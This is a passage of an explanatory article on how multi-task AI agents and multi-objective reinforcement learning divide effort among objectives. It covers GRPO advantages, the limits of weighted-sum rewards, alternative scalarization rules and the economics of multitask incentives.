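# How multi-task agents divide their effort, and why one subgoal can crowd out the others

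## What does it mean for one subgoal to crowd out the others?

*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that had six programming problems to solve and a budget of ten actions, such as compiling a program or running a test. The agent used all ten actions on one problem without solving it, never opened the other five, and scored zero. The same model had solved four of those five in two actions each when it took the problems one at a time.

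So the agent had the ability and the budget, but it divided its effort badly. Something similar happens when a neural network is trained on several tasks and one takes up most of the learning while the others make no progress. It also happens in long research jobs, when an agent keeps looking for information it already has.

### Agents, objectives and effort

An *agent* is a system that repeatedly acts in an environment and observes the result. It chooses its actions by a rule called its *policy*, which is now usually a neural network. In an agent built on a language model, the policy is the language model itself. A *reward* is a number that scores what the agent did, and reinforcement learning trains agents by trial and error on these scores. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard formulation, in which the aim is to find a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards, so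 the agent is trained on a single total even when the designer has several goals.

An *objective* is something the agent is meant to achieve and that someone could score separately, such as each of the six programming problems. A *subgoal* is an intermediate objective that the agent pursues because it serves a larger task. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives retrieving evidence and verifying an answer as examples. The difference affects the value of further effort. A solved programming problem counts on its own, but a fifth search on the same topic is worth only what it adds to the final answer, which may be nothing.

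*Effort* here means the limited resource that the objectives have to share, which they do in two places. The first is training, where the resource is data and parameter updates. Each batch can hold only a limited number of prompts from each task, and every update changes the same network. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, say that when a language model trains on several kinds of reasoning problem at once, some tasks usually dominate the optimisation while others stagnate.

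During a run the network does not change, and the limited resource is tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes), actions or time. An action spent on one problem is unavailable for the others. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) examines coding agents that hand parts of a job to helper agents. It uses the term "load imbalance" for runs in which some activities take so much effort that critical work gets too little. In one of its examples, the main agent spent so much effort on investigation and delegation that it ended with an incomplete software package that would not build.

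The two kinds of failure differ in what happens when the model is later given only the neglected task. If effort was badly divided in training, the model still cannot do the task. If effort was badly divided only during a run, the model may solve the task easily on a second try, as in the example of the ten actions.

### When uneven effort is the right choice

This does not mean that an equal split is ideal. Suppose a worker has ten hours for two projects. The first yields a value of 6√a after *a* hours, and the second yields 3√b after *b* hours. Each additional hour on a project adds less value than the one before, and the first project yields twice as much as the second for the same number of hours.

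| Hours on first / second | Value of first | Value of second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 19.0 | 0 | 19.0 |
| 9 / 1 | 18.0 | 3.0 | 21.0 |
| 8 / 2 | 17.0 | 4.2 | 21.2 |
| 5 / 5 | 13.4 | 6.7 | 20.1 |

The best plan gives the first project four times as many hours as the second. An equal split is worse, but it is better than spending all the hours on the first project.

The *marginal value* of an objective is what a little more effort on it would add. For the two projects, calculus gives marginal values of 3/√a and 1.5/√b per hour. If one is higher, moving time toward that project raises the total, so the two must be equal at the best split. They are equal when *a* is four times *b*. With ten hours, that means 8 and 2, and both marginal values are then about 1.06 per hour. Economists use the same rule for a household dividing its money among goods.

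*Crowding out*, then, means putting effort into one objective when the same effort would add more value on another. The worker who gives all ten hours to the first project does this with the last two, which add 2.0 there but would have added 4.2 on the second project. A lopsided division counts as crowding out only if moving some of the effort would have helped.

The rule depends on diminishing returns. If every hour earns 6 points on the first project and 3 on the second, the marginal values never become equal. Each hour moved to the second project loses 3 points, however little time that project has had so far. The best plan is to spend all ten hours on the first project, which earns 60 points, compared with 54 for the 8 and 2 split that was best before. In this case, an agent is right to ignore the second project.

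Returns can also start at zero and rise later, which language models make a practical matter. Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, had a mathematical language model answer problems at many different lengths and found an S-shaped curve. Below some minimum length it almost always failed, just above it accuracy rose steeply, and after that further tokens brought little and could even do harm. They model the value of *t* tokens on a problem as zero up to a threshold τ and as

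$$\phi(t) = \alpha\,(t-\tau)\,e^{-\beta (t-\tau)}$$

beyond it, where α sets how steeply value rises just past the threshold and β how soon it levels off.

If many such problems share one token budget, every problem that gets any tokens should stop where its marginal value equals the same figure λ, the "shadow price", which is how much one extra token in the budget would add to the total value. But a problem's value must also justify all the tokens it uses, including those used before it reaches its threshold and yields anything. If φ(t) is less than λt even at the best length, the problem should get no tokens. For example, if two problems each need six hours before they yield anything, a worker who splits ten hours equally between them gets nothing. When budgets were scarce, the method that Wan and colleagues built on this principle reached up to three times the accuracy of an equal split.

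The test for crowding out is harder to apply when a subgoal needs a minimum amount of effort, because moving one unit of effort may change nothing where moving several would. In the ten-action case, it makes sense to compare actions in pairs, since none of the four problems was recorded as solved in fewer than two. The agent didn't know those numbers when it was choosing, so spending three actions on a problem that turned out to be hard may have been reasonable at the time. Spending ten while five problems remained unopened is much harder to justify.

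The definition also doesn't specify who decides what an hour is worth. For an agent at work, it has to be the people who set the task. Much crowding out begins when the reward differs from their valuation.

### How a reward becomes an update

Nobody hands out hours in training. What a task gets is a share of the changes to the network, and the share depends on the details of the update rule. For language models that rule usually comes from the family of *policy-gradient* methods. The model produces an answer and the answer receives a reward. Calculus then supplies the direction in which to shift the network's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so as to make that same answer more likely next time. The algorithm multiplies the direction by a score and takes a small step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models this way, writes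 the core of it as

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action *a* in situation *s*, and Ψ for the score. A positive score makes the action more likely, a negative score makes it less likely, and a score of zero leaves its probability unchanged.

The raw reward is a poor score. If every answer earns between 90 and 100 points, each update strongly raises the probability of the answer it is based on, and only the small differences between updates show which answers were better. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, removes much of the noise without changing the expected update. The result is the *advantage*, which measures how much better an attempt did than the average attempt it is compared with.

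Methods differ mainly in where they get that average. Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, trains a second large network to predict it. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, does without the second network: the model makes several attempts at the same prompt, and the algorithm compares them with one another. For a group of *G* attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt *i* is

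$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean. Every token of an attempt gets that attempt's advantage.

Take four attempts at a mathematics problem, one right and three wrong, with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. The sample standard deviation, which divides the squared deviations by three rather than four, is 0.5. The correct attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.5 = −0.5. The update makes the model more likely to answer as it did in the first attempt and less likely to answer as it did in the others. (Dividing by four instead gives 1.73 and −0.58; as *OR Else* (2026) points out, the estimate depends on the convention.)

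Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much different prompts count. With eight attempts, a lone success gets an advantage of 2.47, while a success in a group that splits four and four gets 0.94. Without the division, the advantages would be 0.875 and 0.5, which are much closer together. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division for this reason. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a drawback of dropping it, which is that prompts with one success among many failures can be the hard cases from which a model has most to learn.

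If all four attempts fail, or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator and the standard deviation are zero, and the formula gives 0/0. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that standard implementations set the advantage to zero in that case. Others add a small constant to the denominator, which also makes the advantage zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that when every advantage is zero, the part of the training objective that depends on reward has zero gradient, whatever the parameters are. If the training also includes a penalty for straying from the original model, that penalty still applies, but it carries no information about the task.

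Such a prompt is called a *zero-gradient prompt*. The model uses tokens on four attempts but learns nothing from them, and a problem it always fails has the same effect on the update as one it always solves. Such prompts are common. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to call external software tools and found that up to 80% of prompts yielded no gradient. In the simpler of their two settings, this was true even after a filter had removed the prompts that were much too easy or much too hard.

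Tasks lose different fractions of their prompts this way, so the loss skews training toward some tasks as well as wasting prompts. Suppose two tasks each supply 100 prompts, with four attempts per prompt, and the model solves one task 50% of the time and the other 5% of the time. About 88 prompts from the first task will have both successes and failures, compared with about 19 from the second. The designer gave the tasks equal shares of the data, but the first supplies between four and five times as many prompts that update the network. Ramesh and colleagues found that rates of zero-gradient prompts vary widely between tasks.

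### Four causes

Sometimes the policy that earns the most reward neglects one of the objectives. To train on several objectives at once, a designer usually combines their scores into a single number, a step known as scalarization, and the policy with the highest number may leave one objective near zero. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) warns that designers are largely guessing when they set the weights, because doubling an objective's weight need not double how much of it they get. If the highest-scoring policy neglects an objective, a more powerful learning algorithm only finds that policy faster.

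A goal can also be missing from the reward. Working on it then adds nothing to the total and takes effort away from goals that are rewarded. *InnovatorBench* (2025), a benchmark that gives agents research tasks on language models, suggests a similar reason for their poor use of time: a time limit gives them no feedback that rewards efficiency, so it does not shape their decisions. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on a reading of individual runs and has not been tested.

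An agent can learn some tasks and neglect others even when its reward is highest for doing all of them well. When tasks with conflicting needs share a network, improving one makes another worse, which Crawshaw (2020), in *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, calls negative transfer or destructive interference. Learning can also become lopsided when some tasks have more zero-gradient prompts than others. If a balanced policy would score higher than a lopsided one but training fails to reach it, the problem is in the learning rather than in how the rewards are combined. Ramesh and colleagues find both problems in ordinary multi-task GRPO, because it also maximises an average across tasks, so a large gain on one task makes up for failure on another.

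The remaining possibility is that the agent misjudges its effort during a run, even though its training may have been adequate for each task on its own. Examples include the agent with ten actions and a coding agent in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* that assumed its helpers had two hours when the whole task had a limit of forty minutes. Part of the explanation may be that agents underestimate how much work a task will take. *BAGEN* (2026) reports a pilot in which five leading models estimated, before starting a task, how many tokens they would use on it. All five guessed too low more often than too high, and the models that were weaker at a task were more optimistic about it. An agent that always thinks it is nearly done has little reason to switch tasks. But the pilot looked at one task at a time, so it is an inference that bad estimates also lead agents to divide their effort badly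 among several tasks.

The four causes can contribute to one another. For example, an agent's habits during a run come from its training. If training never penalized it for using tokens, or gave it one problem at a time with a new token budget for each, the agent had no chance to learn when to leave a problem alone.

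## Why can a weighted sum of rewards leave an objective out?

For geometric reasons, the policy with the highest reward may neglect an objective even when the designer gives every objective a large weight.

### Vectors of reward

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning keep the scores for different objectives apart and combine them as late as they can. Their standard model is the *multi-objective Markov decision process*. Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward function. Only the reward function differs from ordinary reinforcement learning. Each step yields a vector, a list with one number per objective, so the value of a policy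 π is a vector too:

$$\mathbf{v}^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{r}_t\right]$$

This is the policy's total reward on each objective per episode, averaged over many episodes. An episode is one complete run of the task.

Vectors of rewards can't always be ranked the way single numbers can. One policy *Pareto dominates* another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of outcomes that no available policy dominates. An agent on the front can gain on one objective only by losing on another.

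Suppose there are two objectives, X and Y, and three possible policies. Per episode, the X-only policy scores (10, 0), the Y-only policy scores (0, 10), and a balanced policy scores (4, 4). None of them dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front, and someone has to decide which is best.

The usual way to decide is *linear scalarization*, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. With weight *w* on X and 1 − *w* on Y, a policy that scores (x, y) gets wx + (1 − w)y. The method is popular because it turns the problem into an ordinary single-objective one. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) points out that existing algorithms then apply directly.

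| Weight on X | X-only (10, 0) | Y-only (0, 10) | Balanced (4, 4) | If balanced scored (7, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.0 | **8.0** | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.40 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | **7.0** |
| 0.49 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 4.0 | **7.0** |
| 0.51 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.0 | **7.0** |
| 0.80 | **8.0** | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

No choice of weights makes the policy that scores (4, 4) the best. Its weighted sum is always 4, while the two extreme policies get 10w and 10(1 − w), which add up to 10, so at least one of them gets 5 or more. A balanced policy that scored (7, 7) would be the best choice for any weight between 0.3 and 0.7.

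On a graph with X on one axis and Y on the other, all the points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights fix its slope. Maximising the sum means moving that line as far outward as it can go while still touching a policy. The segment from (10, 0) to (0, 10) passes through (5, 5), and (4, 4) lies on the inner side of it, so one of the two ends has a higher sum than (4, 4) whatever the weights. In general, maximising a weighted sum can find only policies on the *convex hull*, the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points. It misses any concave region, where the front sags inward.

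This makes weights hard to tune. A designer who sees the agent ignoring X might raise its weight from 0.2 to 0.3 and then to 0.4 without changing the agent's behaviour. Just past 0.5, the agent switches to X and ignores Y completely. No setting in between makes it attend to both. The switching point also depends on the units. If the designer recorded X in units a hundred times smaller, so that the X-only policy scored 1,000, the agent would switch at a weight of about 0.01. *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Terekhov and Gulcehre, 2024) rescales the rewards during training because the sum otherwise favours whichever objective has the larger numbers.

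Leaving an objective out is not a fault if the weighted sum is what people want, just as the worker with constant returns was right to ignore the second project. It becomes a problem when people need some of both objectives, because a weighted sum lets a surplus on one offset a total failure on the other.

### A coin toss changes the answer

So far the agent has had to follow one of three policies in every episode. It could instead toss a coin before each episode and follow the X-only policy on heads and the Y-only policy on tails. Its average score would then be (5, 5), which dominates the balanced policy's (4, 4). The balanced policy is therefore no longer on the front once the agent may randomise.

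Röpke and colleagues note that the Pareto front is always convex when policies may be random. Concave regions appear when policies have to be deterministic, which people often prefer for safety, accountability or ease of interpretation. So the claim that weighted sums miss good compromises holds only if randomly mixing policies can't beat the compromise, or if such mixing is unacceptable.

Even when mixing is allowed, a weighted sum gives the agent no reason to prefer an even mixture. With equal weights, the X-only policy, the Y-only policy and every mixture of the two score 5, so the reward doesn't favour a fair coin over one that always lands heads. With any other weights, one of the two pure policies scores highest. A designer who wants the (5, 5) average has to arrange the mixture deliberately.

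The coin toss also fails one of the objectives in every episode, and whether that matters depends on what the average is used for. Suppose people value an outcome by its lower score, so their utility is u(x, y) = min(x, y). (Methods that train on the worst-performing task use a similar idea.) There are two ways to apply this function to a policy whose results vary. *Scalarized expected return* averages the scores and then takes the utility, u(E[G]), where G is the vector of totals from one episode. *Expected scalarized return* takes the utility of each episode and then averages, E[u(G)].

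| Policy | Average score | Utility of the average | Average of the utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-only | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Y-only | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced | (4, 4) | 4 | **4** |
| Coin toss | (5, 5) | **5** | 0 |

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each criterion. A company that processes many videos a day cares about average power use, throughput and delay, so it can average first and then apply the utility. A patient goes through a treatment once and gets no benefit from the average over other patients, so the utility has to apply to each episode. Most requests to an AI agent look more like the patient's case. Someone who asks for a report that is both accurate and readable gains nothing if half of all users get an accurate but unreadable report and the other half get a readable but inaccurate one. The two criteria always agree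 when the utility is linear, which is why the distinction is easy to overlook.

A designer can also apply the utility at every step and add up the results, which suits immediate harms such as the force of a collision. But this can badly undervalue the balanced policy. Suppose it reaches (4, 4) by earning (1, 0) on four steps and (0, 1) on four others. The smaller number is zero at every step, so the policy's total utility is zero, even though the episode as a whole serves both objectives. Mertens and colleagues argue that one problem can need all three treatments. Their example is scheduling workers who handle toxic substances, where a large dose in a day, a high total over a month and a high average over years each cause separate damage.

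### Rules that can select the balanced policy

*Chebyshev scalarization* replaces the weighted sum with a distance from an ideal. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, describe the standard form. The algorithm records the best value found for each objective, adds a small constant, and calls the result the utopian point **z**. It then prefers the option whose worst weighted shortfall is smallest:

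$$\min_\pi \; \max_i \; w_i\,\lvert v_i^\pi - z_i\rvert$$

If we ignore the small constant, the utopian point for the three policies is (10, 10), which none of them reaches. A policy's distance from this point is its largest weighted shortfall, so a perfect score on X can't make up for a zero on Y. With equal weights, the X-only policy has a weighted shortfall of 0 on X and 0.5 × 10 = 5 on Y, so its distance is 5. The Y-only policy's distance is also 5. The balanced policy has a weighted shortfall of 0.5 × 6 = 3 on each objective, so its distance is 3, the smallest of the three. It remains the closest for any weight on X between 0.375 and 0.625.

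The coin toss complicates this. Its average of (5, 5) has a distance of 2.5, which is better than the balanced policy's 3, but each episode has a distance of 5. The designer still has to choose whether to measure distance on the average or in each episode.

Counting only the worst shortfall also has a drawback. At equal weights, the outcomes (4, 9) and (4, 4) have the same distance, although (4, 9) is better. Röpke and colleagues break such ties with an augmented version, which adds a small term for the other objectives.

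The Chebyshev rule is less dependable in learning than in theory. Shah and Jeewa tested it on Deep Sea Treasure, a small game with a concave front, in which a submarine finds more valuable treasure the further it travels but loses a point with every step. They trained a separate policy for each of 11 weight settings and repeated the experiment ten times. Across this game and a second one, both the linear and the Chebyshev rule often lost good solutions found during training, and both favoured certain regions of the front.

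With *thresholded lexicographic ordering*, the designer sets a minimum for the higher-priority objective, discards every policy below it, and picks the remaining policy that scores highest on the other objective. If X must reach at least 3, the X-only and balanced policies qualify, and the designer picks the balanced one because it scores higher on Y. People often state their wishes this way, asking for something to be safe enough first and then as fast as possible.

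The agent's choice is sensitive to the threshold. If X must reach 5, the balanced policy no longer qualifies and the agent ends up with (10, 0). Even with a threshold of exactly 4, an agent that estimates the balanced policy's score on X as 3.9 also ends up with (10, 0). *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) explains why this is worse than an ordinary estimation error. With one objective, an agent misled by a small error loses only a little, since the two actions must have had similar values, but actions on either side of a threshold can have completely different results.

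### Why these rules are harder to learn

Much of reinforcement learning relies on the *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of a state as the reward for the next step plus the value of the state that follows. *Q-learning* and similar value-based methods use it to estimate the value of each action in each state, and the agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. The agent can ignore how it reached the current state, because the rewards it has already collected add the same amount to the total for every action.

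With a nonlinear utility, the best action can depend on the rewards already collected as well as the current state. Suppose the last step of an episode offers a choice between rewards of (4, 0) and (0, 4), and utility is the smaller of the two totals. An agent that has already earned (4, 0) should take (0, 4), which gives it a utility of 4. An agent that has earned (0, 4) should take (4, 0), even though it is in the same state. The standard fix is to add the rewards collected so far to the state, which makes the learning problem larger.

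Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley showed that even this repair can fail when the environment is random and the utility applies to the average. In their example, Space Traders, a ship carries a shipment from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. For each of the two legs, it can take an indirect route, a direct route with a risk of pirates, or an unreliable teleporter.

| Leg | Route | Chance of success | Average time |
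|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | Indirect | 1.00 | 12 |
| A to B | Direct | 0.90 | 5.5 |
| A to B | Teleport | 0.85 | 0 |
| B to A | Indirect | 1.00 | 10 |
| B to A | Direct | 0.90 | 7.9 |
| B to A | Teleport | 0.85 | 0 |

The goal is to minimize average time while completing at least 88% of missions. The best fixed plan is to fly out directly and return indirectly. This plan succeeds 90% of the time, and it takes 14.5 time units on average because only the nine in ten missions that reach B make the slow return.

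A value-based learner first chooses a return route from planet B, considering only that trip. It rules out the teleporter, whose success rate of 0.85 is below the threshold. The direct and indirect routes both pass, and it chooses the direct one because it is quicker. At planet A, it then evaluates each outbound route on the assumption that it will return directly. Flying direct both ways succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is too low, and teleporting first is lower still. Only the indirect route passes, so the learner flies out indirectly and returns directly. This plan succeeds 90% of the time, the same as the plan it missed, but takes 19.9 units, which is 5.4 units longer.

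The threshold is meant for the whole mission, but the learner applies it separately at each planet. Remembering past rewards doesn't help, because every ship that reaches B has so far scored zero for success, whichever route it took. To choose correctly at B, the agent would need to know how often its missions fail before reaching B.

Choosing between plans at random helps here too. Vamplew and colleagues calculate that an agent that teleports out and returns indirectly on 65% of missions, and takes the safe, indirect route both ways on the rest, succeeds 90.25% of the time and takes 13.2 units on average. That is both more reliable and faster than the best fixed plan. Requiring every mission to meet the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the agent would always take the indirect route both ways, which takes 22 units.

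Ding and colleagues returned to Space Traders with four versions of the learner, training each one 20 times for 20,000 episodes. They redesigned the rewards, gave the agent statistics about all its past episodes, and let it commit to a route for both legs at once. None of these changes was a general solution, and noisy value estimates were a major reason the learners didn't settle on the best plan.

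Vamplew and colleagues list methods that adjust the policy as a whole among the possible solutions. These methods, which include the policy-gradient methods now common for language models, don't choose actions state by state in this way, so the Space Traders failure is weak evidence about how a language model learns. The convex-hull problem still applies to policy-gradient training, because it follows from the objective, not the algorithm.

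### Results on harder fronts

*GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent methods on 19 simulated problems in which a city divides limited resources among competing demands. A single network takes the user's weights as input and should produce the best allocation for them. The paper's own method uses a smoothed form of Chebyshev scalarization because the researchers found weighted sums ineffective on non-convex fronts. The main measure is *hypervolume*, the size of the region that the solutions dominate, divided by the hypervolume of the true front.

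On a baseline problem with a smooth, convex front, the four methods compared scored between 0.889 and 1.000. On the two hardest problems, whose fronts are non-convex and broken into pieces, the best scores were 0.282 and 0.295. On one of these two problems, many solutions scored zero on one of the two objectives and were not the best available on the other. The agent had spent resources on the objective that scored zero, but too little to earn any reward.

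The shape of the front doesn't fully explain these scores. Rewards in the two problems are also sparse, so the agents had trouble finding them. Results varied widely too. Across five training runs per method, the score of 0.282 had a standard deviation of 0.213.

Other work suggests that, on many problems, the way training uses the weighted sum is a bigger obstacle than the sum itself. Terekhov and Gulcehre trained a single network on randomly chosen linear weights and found that it covered the Pareto front of Deep Sea Treasure well. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, also kept linear weights and beat earlier methods on standard benchmarks with up to nine objectives. They found that improving different objectives required opposite changes to the network in 36% to 53% of training steps.

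An action might have an advantage of +3 on X and −3 on Y. If the algorithm adds the two before it computes the update, the result is zero, and the network learns nothing from an action that mattered a lot to both objectives. Ambadkar and colleagues found that adding this early removed 60% to 65% of the total size of the advantages. Their method computes a separate update term for each objective, limits how much each term can change the policy, and applies the weights only at the end. If the method had neither these nonlinear limits nor separate rescaling of each objective's advantages, weighting late would give the same result as weighting early.

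A high hypervolume with linear weights suggests that, on common benchmarks, much of what looked like a limit of the weighted sum was poor optimisation. The geometric limit still holds, since no linear weights make (4, 4) the best of the three policies. A designer who finds one objective at zero can't tell from that alone whether the weighted sum or poor optimisation is responsible.

### Is one number enough?

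These technical questions reflect a dispute over whether a single reward can represent everything an agent should care about. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. In a rich environment, a squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead rivals who might steal them, so it needs no separate goals for perception, memory or social skill. They suggest that even a reward of one point per round pebble could lead an agent to learn about tides, build tools and found a company. Their reward is a single number, which they say can represent weighted combinations of objectives. They regard multi-objective learning as a special case whose solutions don't usually generalise.

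In their reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021; journal version 2022) accept that agents maximise reward but deny that the reward can be a single number. Weighted sums miss concave parts of the Pareto front, and no single number can represent a strict order of priorities. They also argue that scalar reward is the special case, because a scalar is a vector with one entry. A method for vectors therefore handles scalars too, but the reverse doesn't hold. An agent that learns about each objective separately can also adapt quickly when priorities change, because it has information that an agent shown only the total lacks.

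Vamplew and colleagues also make a biological argument. Evolution selects only for reproduction, but the animals it produces have separate drives for food, water, warmth and company, and the value of each changes with the animal's condition. The researchers agree that a scalar reward is enough for knowledge, learning and imitation, and that an agent with one reward might in theory develop several internal ones, as animals have. But they think it more practical to build the objectives in.

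The two papers partly address different claims. Silver and colleagues say in a footnote that their hypothesis is about which abilities arise from pursuing a goal, and they distinguish it from the older *reward hypothesis*, which holds that a reward can express any goal. The concave front is a problem for the reward hypothesis, and only if "scalar reward" means a weighted sum. A designer who cares about single episodes could instead give the agent a reward of min(x, y) at the end of each episode. This reward is still a single number, and maximising it selects the balanced policy.

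*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which goals a scalar reward can express. It treats a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over histories, and considers rewards that depend only on the agent's latest experience. Such a reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The preferences must cover every pair of options (completeness) and contain no cycles (transitivity). Mixing two options with the same third option must not reverse the preference between them (independence). For options ranked best, middle and worst, some gamble between the best and the worst must be exactly as good as the middle one (continuity). Finally, putting the same first step before two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a fixed discount (temporal γ-indifference).

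Goals about averages tend to break the independence axiom. In Space Traders, taking the indirect route both ways meets the required 88% success rate, while teleporting out and returning indirectly succeeds only 85% of the time, so the indirect plan is preferable. But mixing each plan with the indirect plan in a 65 to 35 ratio reverses the preference, because the mixture with teleporting meets the requirement and is much faster. Maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward cannot produce this reversal, because the value of a mixture is always the weighted average of the values of its parts.

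The main disagreement is whether this counts against scalar rewards or against such goals. Bowling and colleagues regard the axioms as conditions of rationality, and note that vector rewards gain their extra expressive power by breaking at least one of them. Their view has some merit. An agent that tosses the coin to get a (5, 5) average, and sees it land on X, now faces an outcome of (10, 0), which has a utility of zero. Judged from that moment, it should abandon the plan and follow the balanced policy. But the company with thousands of videos to process has good reason to care about its average delay, and it can keep to a mixed plan without confusion.

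*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) agrees with Vamplew and colleagues' conclusion but rejects part of their reasoning. It argues that having many drives proves little, because a fixed formula can combine them. Such a formula can also value food more when an animal is hungry, provided the state includes hunger. The paper attributes the difficulty instead to drives that act as minimum requirements. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, makes a more basic objection, denying that maximising reward of any kind explains activities such as perception and language.

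*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out that expressive power is only one criterion for choosing a reward. Scalar rewards became standard largely because they suit dynamic programming, the family of methods built on the Bellman equation. Chebyshev distances and thresholds lose this advantage.

In their reply, Vamplew and colleagues argue that keeping objectives separate helps people oversee an agent. They don't expect engineers to specify the right trade-off at the first attempt. If the objectives stay separate, people can see what a policy gave up and choose another from the front. *LEMUR* (2026) raises a related concern about language models, whose usual training turns human judgements into a single score that can mix up distinct criteria. In the three-policy example with equal weights, a training log that records only the weighted sum shows 5 for the X-only policy and 4 for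 the balanced one. The X-only policy's zero on Y is visible only if the log keeps both scores.

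## What happens to goals that the reward does not measure?

A training log can track only the objectives that someone has measured. Many things people want from an agent are hard to measure, such as code that other programmers can easily change, and designers often leave them out of the reward. Economists studied the same problem in human workplaces long before anyone trained a language model, and found that it can be better not to reward the measurable goals either.

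### Paying for one task out of two

In a *principal-agent problem*, a principal, such as an employer, pays an agent, such as an employee, to do work, but the pay can depend only on what the principal observes. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies agents who have several tasks. One of its examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The tests cover basic skills, and critics of such schemes fear that teachers will neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

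Suppose the teacher spends effort t₁ on basic skills and t₂ on what the tests miss. The school pays 1 for each unit of t₁ and nothing for t₂, plus a fixed wage. Both kinds of teaching are equally tiring, so the personal cost of the work depends only on the total. If that cost is half the square of the total, the teacher picks the efforts that maximise

$$t_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(t_1+t_2)^2$$

Raising t₁ changes this figure at a rate of 1 − (t₁ + t₂). Raising t₂ changes it at a rate of −(t₁ + t₂), which is negative whenever the teacher does any work. So the teacher keeps t₂ at zero and raises t₁ until 1 − t₁ reaches zero, at t₁ = 1.

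Economists call this a corner solution. It can occur even when the second task is paid. If that task paid 0.9 per unit, the teacher would still ignore it, because the same effort earns 1 on the first task.

If pupils need some of both kinds of teaching, the school gets nothing useful for its money. But with this cost function, dropping the bonus doesn't help, because a teacher on a fixed wage would do no work. Holmstrom and Milgrom instead assume that people like working up to a point and need incentives only beyond it. To represent this, let the cost be ½(t₁ + t₂ − 1)², which is lowest at a total effort of 1. Let the school value the result at 4t₁t₂, which is zero if either kind of teaching is missing.

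| Bonus per unit of t₁ | t₁ | t₂ | Total effort | Value to the school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | **1** |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |

Without a bonus, the teacher has no preference about how to divide the hours, so they follow the school's request for an even split. With even a tiny bonus, the teacher puts all their effort into basic skills. A larger bonus produces more work but still no value. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a general version: if the job is worthless without the unmeasured work, the best contract that combines a fixed wage with a rate for measured work sets the rate at zero. They use this to explain why home renovation contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, since the owner can't measure attention to detail.

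The result is so stark because the two tasks are perfect substitutes for the teacher. In the more general model, if the employer measures the first task exactly and the worker does some of both, the best rate of pay for it is

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

B₁ and B₂ are the values of one more unit of each task. The C terms describe the curvature of the worker's cost function, and their ratio is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. The employer should therefore pay the value of a measured unit minus the value of the unmeasured effort it displaces. Suppose a unit of either task is worth 1. If each measured unit displaces a full unmeasured unit, the best rate is 0, and if it displaces half a unit, the best rate is 0.5. If working on the measured task makes the other easier, so that each measured unit adds half an unmeasured unit,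 the best rate is 1.5.

An employer can also separate the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that when two identical workers put in different amounts of total effort, it is best to give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the tasks that are hardest to measure. The employer can then offer the first worker strong incentives without drawing effort away from the hard-to-measure tasks. This fails when the tasks can't be separated, as when a factory worker can trade care for speed on the same item. The employer can also forbid competing activities. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that rigid bureaucratic rules are a sensible response to work that is hard to measure.

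### From contracts to reward functions

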